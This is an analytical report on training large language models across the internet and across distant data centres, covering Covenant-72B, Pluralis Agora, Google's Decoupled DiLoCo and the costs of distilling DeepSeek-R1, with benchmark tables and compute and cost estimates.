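Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join the training run, and paid these peers in tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for computing work. Some peers could try to collect rewards for useless updates, so a program called Gauntlet applied samples of the updates to the model and measured whether its prediction error fell. Gauntlet also assigned each peer its own text to train on. If an update reduced the error more on other text than on the assigned text, the peer had probably copied someone else's work, and Gauntlet gave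 it a negative score.

With open participation, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet left out about 31% of them. Some of the excluded updates were probably copied or faulty, but others came from spare peers that Covenant AI wanted available in case others dropped out. The contributing peers used about 260,000 B200-hours, which would cost $2.5 million at the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour. If the other peers were also training, the total rises to 380,000 hours and $3.6 million.

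All the peers had modern GPUs, so the run is not a test of the mixed hardware that a glut would probably release. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, suggest giving each peer i its own number of local steps, Hᵢ, chosen so that

communication time + Hᵢ × time per step

is the same for everyone. A peer with old GPUs or a slow line would then do fewer steps, and the others would not have to wait for it.

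### How good the model is

The table gives the main results before fine-tuning, with operations calculated by the 6ND rule. Consilience, by Nous Research, is another model trained over the internet. The tests are multiple-choice. ARC has school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and the others test everyday reasoning.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
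|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Internet | Internet | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Operations | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
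| ARC-Easy | 71.8% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA | 77.4% | 76.1% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8% | 35.2% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 63.7% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 63.3% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is clearly better than the earlier models pretrained over the internet. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four options. Covenant-72B scored higher than the two models trained on clusters on some tests and lower on others.

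This comparison can't show how much training over the internet reduced the model's quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023, K2 dates from 2024, and each developer used different training data. Covenant AI trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, and better data could have made up for losses from the training method. Measuring those losses would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster. Lidin and colleagues did this only in small experiments, where SparseLoCo did better than ordinary training on the ARC tests and MMLU.

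After fine-tuning, the results were more mixed. Covenant-72B's chat version beat K2's at following instructions (64.7% to 45.5%) and on MATH, a set of competition problems (26.3% to 19.1%), but lost on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic (63.9% to 79.0%). It scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large both scored about 75%. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark compares Covenant-72B to a good standard model of 2023 or 2024.

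Differences in training compute explain much of this gap. Training Trinity Large took almost three times as many operations as training Covenant-72B, DeepSeek-V3 seven times as many, and Llama 3.1 405B eighty times as many. Kaplan gave a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is about 210 times the Covenant-72B total.

### What more replicas cost

An internet run can grow by adding peers, but each additional replica makes the computation less effective. Epoch AI takes its estimate from a 2025 study of DiLoCo by Zachary Charles and colleagues, in which going from one replica to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor, the penalty for R replicas is

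R^(log 1.5 / log 8) ≈ R^0.195

This gives 1.8 for 20 replicas, 2.6 for 128 and 6 for 10,000, so a run with 10,000 replicas would need six times as many operations as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. The trend was measured only up to eight replicas, and 10,000 is more than a thousand times that.

More replicas process more text between updates to the shared model, which is one reason to expect a penalty. In the Covenant run, 17 peers processed about 200 million tokens per round. With 128 peers, each round would use 1.5 billion, so the run's 1.1 trillion tokens would allow only about 730 shared updates. As with very large batches, the extra text improves the direction of each update but cannot fully make up for having fewer of them.

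Better methods may reduce the penalty. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 128 replicas of a model with 134 million weights. In its method, also called SPICE, each replica keeps its own version of the model and sends a selection of its weights to a new random half of the others every round. The table gives the final prediction error.

| Method | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 128 replicas |
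|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data parallelism | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.42 |
| SPICE | 3.19 | 3.20 | 3.23 |

SPICE's results worsened much less than SparseLoCo's as the number of replicas grew. But the replicas in this test exchanged data after every step, so it is weak evidence about runs with 30 or 500 local steps. The gap between SPICE and standard training may also widen with model size. At 32 replicas, it was 0.07 for a model with 551 million weights and 0.03 for the smaller model.

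The hypothetical buyer of 128 lots of 128 H100s would need about 450 years for a standard Llama 3.1 405B run over lines of 1 gigabit per second. If the lots instead took 500 local steps between exchanges and sent all the differences at 4 bits each, the local steps would take 50 minutes and the exchange about 54 minutes. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, sends the model in portions while training continues, so the GPUs could compute more than 90% of the time. Training on the same 15.6 trillion tokens would then take about 72 days, or about six months with 2.6 times as much computation to offset the penalty.

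So the internet connection no longer rules out a run of this size in theory, but the run would still be risky. The original DiLoCo experiments used models of at most 400 million weights, a thousandth of the size, and the 15.6 trillion tokens would allow only about 1,900 shared updates.

### Splitting the model between peers

All the methods so far require each peer to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, the weights, gradient and optimizer averages take 576 GB at two bytes per number, and the unsent differences add 144 GB. A server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB of GPU memory, but one with eight H100s has 640 GB. Covenant AI saved GPU memory by moving the unsent differences to the server's ordinary memory during the local steps and swapping them with the optimizer's averages for the exchange.

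A gaming GPU with 24 GB could train a model of at most 3 billion weights this way. Pluralis Research's system, Agora, uses pipeline parallelism to divide the model between peers, so that each holds only a few layers. But the intermediate results for every text must then cross the internet each time one peer passes its work to the next. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-weight model, for which the results for one text of about 4,000 tokens are 67 MB and take about 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. With 32 layers and one layer per peer, a forward pass would take nearly three minutes.

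Pluralis reduces this traffic about 100-fold by changing the model. Normally a layer can output any combination of about 4,000 numbers per token. Pluralis restricts the weights so that about 40 numbers are enough to describe each token's output exactly. The sender transmits those 40 and the receiver reconstructs the full output, so each handover in the example takes 0.05 seconds. The compression loses nothing, but restricting the weights could make the model less capable.

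*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public run with this method in July 2026. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The 330 contributors mostly used consumer GPUs at home. Agora divided the model into seven stages, and many peers held a copy of each. Coordinating programs, which need no GPU, sent each batch through one peer per stage, gave faster peers more work and routed around those that had failed. Peers in the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background.

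The system kept training as peers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a cluster of H100s. Its training error stayed close to that of a reference run in a cluster; Covenant-72B has no such direct comparison. In smaller tests with 1 billion weights, training still worked when peers differed tenfold in speed, but got worse when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging.

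Pluralis-8B is much smaller than Covenant-72B and took about an eighteenth of the computation to train. Splitting a model is also less useful for the GPUs that a neocloud's failure would release, because a group of 128 H100s can already hold a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Agora would be more useful for people with single servers or gaming GPUs, and for very large mixture-of-experts models.

### Larger models, but no larger runs

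Several projects have since announced internet training runs for models larger than Covenant-72B, but none has reported using more computation. In June 2026 Macrocosmos, another company on Bittensor, presented a 100-billion-weight model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls it the largest internet pretraining run so far and reports about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. The model was split into 16 pipeline stages, each on a single A100. The run used 48 A100s in five American data centres, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*.

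At the reported 30% of their rated speed, those 48 GPUs would need more than eight years to train the model on 2 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Orion-100B was an early demonstration of the method and did not produce a finished model. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer trained a 176-billion-weight model across four internet-connected machines in May. That was probably also an early demonstration that did not produce a finished model.

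Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April, a month after publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's projects. The price of Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours. Dare promised new projects outside the network, but Covenant AI does not appear to have announced a larger training run since.

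Steeves relaunched Covenant AI's part of the network as Teutonic, to train a model with a trillion weights. According to TAO Daily, the developer of the best model receives all the payments until someone produces a better one. By August, Teutonic had released dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion weights. Its planned successor has 110 billion, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a version with only random weights and no pretraining.

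Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started a much larger training run than Covenant-72B's in August, using donated GPUs. Its mixture-of-experts model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them per token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, or 792 GPUs, with a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times that of Covenant-72B. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December.

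### Could an internet run reach the frontier?

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet at the scale of the largest models was technically feasible, but that developers using this method were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The question also matters for regulation, because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that the largest training runs take place in a few big data centres, which governments can find.

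Epoch AI argues that developers have not yet combined all the available ways to save bandwidth. It estimates that using 4-bit messages and sending only a quarter of the values would allow a model 8 times as large as INTELLECT-1. Such a model would also need 8 times as many tokens, so the run could use 64 times the computation. Sending data during training would allow another factor of 4, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still less than the Llama 3.1 405B run. A larger run would need stronger compression, like Covenant AI's, or faster connections. Epoch AI considers unreliable machines and dishonest participants solvable problems, and the Covenant and Agora runs support that view.

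Its doubts are about supply. The largest internet runs grew about 20-fold per year from 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs overall, but they were still 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. To judge whether they could continue, Epoch AI looked at three comparisons:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.
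- **Bitcoin** miners have about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.
- **The world's stock of AI chips** was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest single site had less than 2% of it. Many of the others may sit idle for long periods.

Epoch AI concluded from the first two that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times. It put the Covenant network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and said the largest data centres were about 300 times as fast. But the Covenant run's settings imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the largest data centres were probably closer to 4,000 times as fast. Epoch AI's growth range also fits the lower speed better.

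Folding@home is a weak comparison for pretraining. Its tasks were independent, so a home computer could finish one without exchanging data with other computers, and most volunteers' GPUs could not have held a large model. Bitcoin shows that people will install expensive equipment for a decentralised network if it pays. But the Bitcoin network pays miners automatically in a currency they can sell, whereas a training run needs a funder or a model that earns money afterwards. Covenant AI relied on Bittensor's tokens, and its dispute with Steeves shows how quickly such funding can stop. Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's plan for institutions to pretrain a shared open model, could avoid that problem if the members contribute GPUs they already own.

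The trend has also slowed, with no internet run passing Covenant-72B in the nine months since its report. If runs kept growing 20-fold per year, they would pass Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations by early 2028. But growth has become expensive now that the runs are larger. At late-November rents, the Covenant run would cost $2.5–3.6 million, a run 20 times as large $50–72 million, and one 400 times as large at least $1 billion.

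A glut would lower those costs. If rents fell by three-quarters, the same money would pay for four times as much computation, but that is less than six months of growth at the old rate. The glut would also make ordinary clusters cheaper, and most developers who could afford one would choose it over scattered GPUs.

The 128 lots are worth renting only if they cost less than about 36% of the cluster price, because the replica penalty and the slower exchange together multiply the GPU-hours by about 2.8. If rents fell equally everywhere, the cluster would always be cheaper. Scattered lots could compete if Musk is right that prices for small lots and large clusters are moving apart. With small lots at the break-even rent of $0.76 and a cluster still at $2.95, the Llama-sized run would cost about $55 million on scattered H100s and $77 million in a cluster.

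That advantage shrinks as the run grows. By Epoch AI's estimate, one per cent of the world's stock is 157,000 H100s, or about 1,200 groups of 128. In 100 days they could do 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but the extrapolated penalty for 1,200 replicas is a factor of 4, so the result would be only as good as 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in one cluster. At $0.76 per GPU-hour, the scattered GPUs would cost about $286 million, slightly more than the $279 million for the equivalent cluster time at $2.95.

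## Decoupled DiLoCo: pretraining across one company's distant data centres

In April 2026 Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, a method for pretraining one model in several distant data centres that do not have to wait for one another. In the Covenant-72B run, by contrast, all the peers stopped training every 30 batches to exchange updates. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo for its own sites and AI chips, called TPUs, but in a glut, someone who bought several clusters of about 2,000 GPUs from failed neoclouds might want to join them the same way.

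### Sending a model in pieces

Google's method builds on Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, tested on models of up to 4 billion weights. In basic DiLoCo, the groups of GPUs stop to exchange their changes to all the weights at once. The streaming version differs in three ways:

- It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them in turn. The total amount of data stays the same, but it crosses the network in a steady flow instead of a burst.
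- The GPUs keep training while a fragment is in transit.
- It rounds the values it sends to 4 bits.

In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, links of 1–5 gigabits per second (Gbps) were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, for models of 1 billion to 100 billion weights, while ordinary training needed 100–300 Gbps. Larger models hardly needed faster links, because each step takes longer and leaves more time to send data. But the groups of chips still had to synchronise, so one slow group delayed all the others.

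The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this restriction. Each group of chips, called a learner, holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own text. A central program, the synchronizer, keeps the shared version of the weights on ordinary processors. In Google's tests the model had 24 fragments, and one was due for exchange at every step:

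1. After each step, every learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, the quorum. Google usually set this to one.
3. It then waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that more learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and averages their changes.
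5. It updates the shared fragment and sends it to all the learners, which overwrite their own copies and continue training.

The grace window uses only spare time. A fragment may take two steps to go out and come back, so

grace window ≤ γ × (2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to exchange the fragment)

where γ is a safety margin below 1. If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum 1 second and the exchange 4 seconds, there are 5 seconds to spare, and the learners train throughout.

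In the average, each learner's changes have the weight

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that has taken half as many steps as the others, with batches of the same size, therefore counts half as much. A learner that has taken the same number of steps with batches half the size counts a quarter as much, because smaller batches give a less reliable direction.

Simple averaging also makes the changes too small. The learners' changes are nearly at right angles to one another, so the average of M changes of length R has a length of about R/√M, or a quarter of R with 16 learners. For most of the model, Google averages the lengths and directions separately, then combines the two. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2% to 33.6%.

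### When a learner stalls

Suppose a network switch fails and stops one of eight learners. The other seven keep training, so the run loses an eighth of its computing power. When the next fragment is due, the synchronizer receives seven reports, waits until the grace window ends, and gives the missing learner a weight of zero.

If the learner recovers soon, it applies the updates that arrived in the meantime and carries on. Some of its weights are slightly out of date, but the synchronizer replaces every fragment within the next 24 steps. Its next contributions count for less because it has processed fewer tokens.

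After a long failure, a learner requests a fresh copy of the weights and the optimizer's two averages from a healthy learner, which keeps training while it sends them. The recovering learner stores any new fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them at the end. The transfer can take up to 24 steps without delaying the other learners. The same procedure lets a new learner join partway through a run.

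### How good the models are

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained versions of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, with ordinary training and with Decoupled DiLoCo. The table compares the two methods in runs without failures, with eight learners for Decoupled DiLoCo. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Weights | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled |
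|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 69.8% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion per token | 170 billion | 68.4% | 67.9% | 54.9% | 55.1% |

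Google's announcement, by Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives overall averages of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for ordinary training.

A small loss could go unnoticed in these scores. Epoch AI estimated that using eight replicas has the same effect as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. In Google's tests of the 2-billion-weight model, training on ten times as many tokens raised the text score by 6.7 points and the image score by 9.6. At that rate, cutting computation by a factor of 1.5 would lower the scores by only about 1.2 and 1.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a single comparison. But over the six comparisons, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged only 0.1 points lower on text and 0.3 lower on images, so its penalty was probably smaller than Epoch AI estimated.

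All these models were small. The largest run in the table took about 3 × 10²² operations, a sixteenth of the Covenant-72B total. With 16 learners instead of eight, the 2-billion-weight model's image score fell from 37.6% to 33.6%, although its text score hardly changed. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team expects larger models and more training to reduce this drop.

Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners spread over four US regions. According to Douillard, the links between them ran at 2–5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. At 2 Gbps, sending all 12 billion weights at two bytes each takes 96 seconds, while sending an average fragment takes 4 seconds.

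The Decoupled DiLoCo Team called the comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning ordinary training across regions would reserve more bandwidth. The team reported only the speed for this run, so the evidence on model quality comes from the smaller models.

### Where the bandwidth figures come from

Google's best-known figures, 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbps for ordinary training, come from a simulation of a model with 5 billion weights, trained across eight sites in steps of 1 second. They are the link speeds needed for the chips to compute 95% of the time.

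A rough calculation gives similar results. At two bytes per value, the gradient is 10 GB. When eight sites add up their gradients in a ring, each sends 2 × 7/8 = 1.75 times that amount, or 140 gigabits, at every step. Decoupled DiLoCo sends one twenty-fourth as much per step and can spread each transfer over two steps, so it needs about 2.9 Gbps, compared with 3.3 in the simulation. Sending 4-bit values instead of 16-bit ones cuts the required bandwidth to a quarter.

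The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, with eight sites and 6-second steps, gives about 10 Gbps per site. Ordinary training would need 1,900 Gbps.

A learner that has lost everything needs much faster links to recover. It must receive three numbers per weight, or 2.4 TB for Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes each. Sending that within 24 steps would require about 135 Gbps. At 10 Gbps it would take 32 minutes, and the other learners would have to pause for most of that time. Such a loss should be rare in a cluster of 2,048 H100s, which can hold 16 copies of the model and could usually restore a failed copy from one of the others.

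### The failure simulation

Google simulated training on up to 2.4 million chips. It worked out when failures would occur and removed the affected chips' share of the batch from real runs on thousands of chips. The table gives the percentage of chip time spent on useful training. A rigid system stops completely at each failure. An elastic one pauses for tens of seconds, then continues without the affected chips.

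| Simulated chips | Rigid | Elastic | Decoupled, 2 learners | Decoupled, 8 learners | Decoupled, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

Google's announcement compares the 88% for eight learners at 1.2 million chips only with the rigid system's 27%, which suggests more than three times as much useful work. The elastic system's 58% is the fairer comparison because Google already uses elastic systems, and it puts the gain at about 50%.

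The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year, a rate the Decoupled DiLoCo Team chose arbitrarily. At that rate, 1.2 million chips have a failure every 26 seconds. The Llama run had one unexpected interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, so 870,000 H100s would fail as often as 150,000 of Google's simulated chips. The first row is therefore the most relevant to today's largest sites. In that row, eight learners raise useful time from 88% to 98%.

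A buyer with 16,384 GPUs would gain even less, since Meta's run on that many GPUs already spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Old or badly maintained GPUs may fail more often, which would increase the benefit.

### Mixing chip generations

Google tested mixed hardware with a 2-billion-weight model trained on 26 billion tokens. Four learners used TPU v5p chips and the other four used a different generation, which the Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls v5e in one place and v6e in another. The announcement says v6e. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added artificial speed differences of another 10%.

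| Setting | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

The grace window let Google avoid the idle time with almost no loss of quality. Without it, the synchronizer usually updated the model from one learner at a time, and quality fell sharply.

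Second-hand GPUs would differ much more than this. By rated speed, a B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and 7.2 times as fast as an A100. A buyer could compensate by putting more GPUs in the learners that use slower chips, since 128 B200s have about the same total rated speed as 290 H100s or 920 A100s. But the clusters that come up for sale may not be the right sizes.

*HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) tested five workers whose steps took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds. The synchronizer applied each worker's changes as soon as they arrived. The fastest worker supplied 58% of the updates, and the two slowest together supplied 12%. By the time a slow worker's changes arrived, the shared model had already been updated 14 to 17 times on average, so some of the changes pointed in the wrong direction.

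The HeLoCo method compares each part of a late update with the shared model's recent direction. It keeps the parts that agree and weakens those that point the opposite way. This lowered the final prediction error from 7.89 to 7.35, compared with 7.41 for an earlier correction method. Giving slow workers fewer local steps evened out the contributions but did not consistently improve the result. The experiment shows that large speed differences between workers cause trouble, but the model was tiny and still predicted text very badly, so there is little evidence that HeLoCo would fix the problem in a serious run.

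The test closest to a buyer's situation used three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues combined NVIDIA H100s at Snellius in the Netherlands with AMD MI250X chips at LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights, using a version of DiLoCo that let any site leave or join.

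In one test, the fast site sat idle 75% of the time when each site got the same amount of work per step. Giving it five times as many texts per step cut the idle time to 8%. But the model was worse, with a perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training at one site.

This loss is much larger than any in Google's tests. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps instead of every 24. The run also used only about 4 billion tokens, and Google found its method weakest on short runs. The settings were far from ideal too, since a higher learning rate improved ordinary training from 28.2 to 24.5. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that training across sites is currently "operational rather than competitive". It lets researchers combine allocations of computing time that they would otherwise have to use separately.

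### Ordinary training over fast links

A company that can afford fast links between its sites does not need DiLoCo. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Training was 96% as fast as in a single data centre. The GPUs at each site first added up their gradients, then exchanged the sums in small pieces while computation continued. Because the two sites combined their gradients at every step, the method should not reduce the model's quality.

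NVIDIA does not give the link's capacity. If the GPUs were H100s and each batch had 16 million tokens, as in the Llama run, a step would take about 22 seconds. Sending 680 GB of gradients in that time would require about 250 Gbps in each direction.

Other projects have joined sites in similar ways. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a test with 64 Huawei chips in three data centres linked by a dedicated optical network. Haim, a marketing director at the network company DriveNets, reports that DriveNets joined two sites 83 km apart for WhiteFiber, a company that rents out GPUs. A buyer might therefore find that some GPU rental companies have already connected their sites.

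Epoch AI has worked out a much larger design, with 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would use 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days. Each step would take about 5 seconds, and the sites would exchange full gradients in about a fifth of a second over links of 6 million Gbps. The 4,800 km network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

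That network is cheap compared with the sites it connects, but still expensive. Epoch AI's figures imply that 1,000 km of new fibre would cost about $60 million, which could exceed the cost of the GPU time for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A buyer of scattered clusters would do better to lease existing lines.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus and to spread out mainly when no single site has enough power, because using several sites means more permits, more engineering and more points of failure.

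### Who gains, and what a buyer would have to build

Decoupled DiLoCo is most useful to companies that already own many sites. Douillard writes that it can turn unused chips into useful capacity wherever they are. In one test, Google raised the number of learners from 4 to 16 for part of a run while keeping the total computation fixed. The run took 38% less time, compared with 20% less when ordinary training used the same extra chips. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, expects such capacity to supplement the largest clusters but not replace them. The method could suit a company like SpaceX, which had trouble connecting its campuses.

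A buyer of several mid-sized clusters could benefit too. Eight clusters of 2,048 H100s have as many GPUs as Meta's Llama cluster, but each is small enough to be among those Musk said were getting cheaper. With Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5, the Llama run would take 39 million GPU-hours and cost $30 million at the break-even rent of $0.76 per GPU-hour, compared with $77 million on a single cluster at $2.95. The eight clusters would be cheaper overall if they rented for less than two-thirds of the single cluster's price per GPU-hour, whereas 128 small lots had to cost less than about 36% of it.

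Some of the software is public. Prime Intellect has released code for basic DiLoCo. PyTorch's *torchft*, which is free, keeps a training job going when part of it fails. *Semi synchronous training in combination using TorchFT* explains how to use it with DiLoCo, and AMD's *Resilient Large-Scale Training* describes running *torchft* on AMD's GPUs. NVIDIA has built its multi-site method into Megatron-Core, its public training software.

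The newer methods have less public code to build on. Google does not appear to have released its code for Decoupled DiLoCo, which runs on Pathways, its system for directing work across many chips. Forgather's *diloco architecture* documents independent code that can send fragments and let workers run at their own pace, and an independent developer's page, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, describes a small version of Google's method. Neither implementation appears to have been used to train a large model across several sites.

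The buyer would therefore have to adapt this code and build much of the rest:

- **Connections between sites.** *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and incompatible software among the main obstacles to joining GPUs from different institutions. Palanciyan and colleagues had to write a second version of their exchange for sites that allowed only short web requests.
- **A way to divide the training text.** A fixed split fails when sites differ in speed or drop out. Palanciyan and colleagues' coordinator lends each site a block of text at a time and takes it back if the site stops reporting. Sites left four times in a run of nearly 24 hours, and no text was lost or used twice.
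- **A reliable synchronizer.** For Llama 3.1 405B, the shared weights and the outer optimizer's momentum take 3.2 TB at four bytes per number. Ordinary server memory is enough, but a failure here would affect every site.
- **Matching checkpoints.** If each cluster saved its state independently, the saved copies might not fit together after a crash. Google's synchronizer marks a particular step in its messages, and each learner saves its state when it receives the mark.
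- **Trial runs.** The buyer would have to find settings for a model more than 40 times the size of the largest one for which Google has published quality results.

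## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: copying skills with fine-tuning on a few GPUs

Someone with only a few GPUs can skip pretraining by downloading a pretrained model and fine-tuning it. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how much fine-tuning can improve such a model. It had used RL to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from an intermediate version of R1. Five of the six solved at least half the problems in a mathematics competition on which GPT-4o solved 9%.

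### What the students learned

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made the examples. The teacher answered each problem in mathematics, programming, science or logic several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers with readable reasoning in a single language. That left about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000, on subjects such as writing and translation, came from the methods and data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the whole set had about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student went through it two or three times.

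The table gives the students' scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The GPU-hours are estimates from the 6ND rule, assuming three passes through the examples on H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. The costs use the late-November rent of $2.95 per GPU-hour.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
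| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 82 | $240 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 380 | $1,100 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 440 | $1,300 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 760 | $2,200 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,700 | $5,100 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 3,800 | $11,200 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% | – | – |

None of the six distilled models matched R1. All were fine-tuned on the same examples, so the differences between them come mostly from the models they started from. The smallest did well at mathematics for its size, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen 7B started from a version that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and it beat the slightly larger Llama 8B on AIME but not on programming.

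Fine-tuning Llama 8B took at most 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of what Meta used to pretrain the similar Llama 3 8B. So little training probably added few facts. It mainly made the student models reason at length using knowledge from earlier training.

### Distillation compared with RL on the same model

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model with RL, without examples from R1. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each, so the model made over 5 million attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and science.

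| Test | Trained by RL | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The RL run probably also took more computation than distillation. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the model generated 26 billion tokens. Generating each token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so the run would have taken about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.6 to 4 times as many as distillation.

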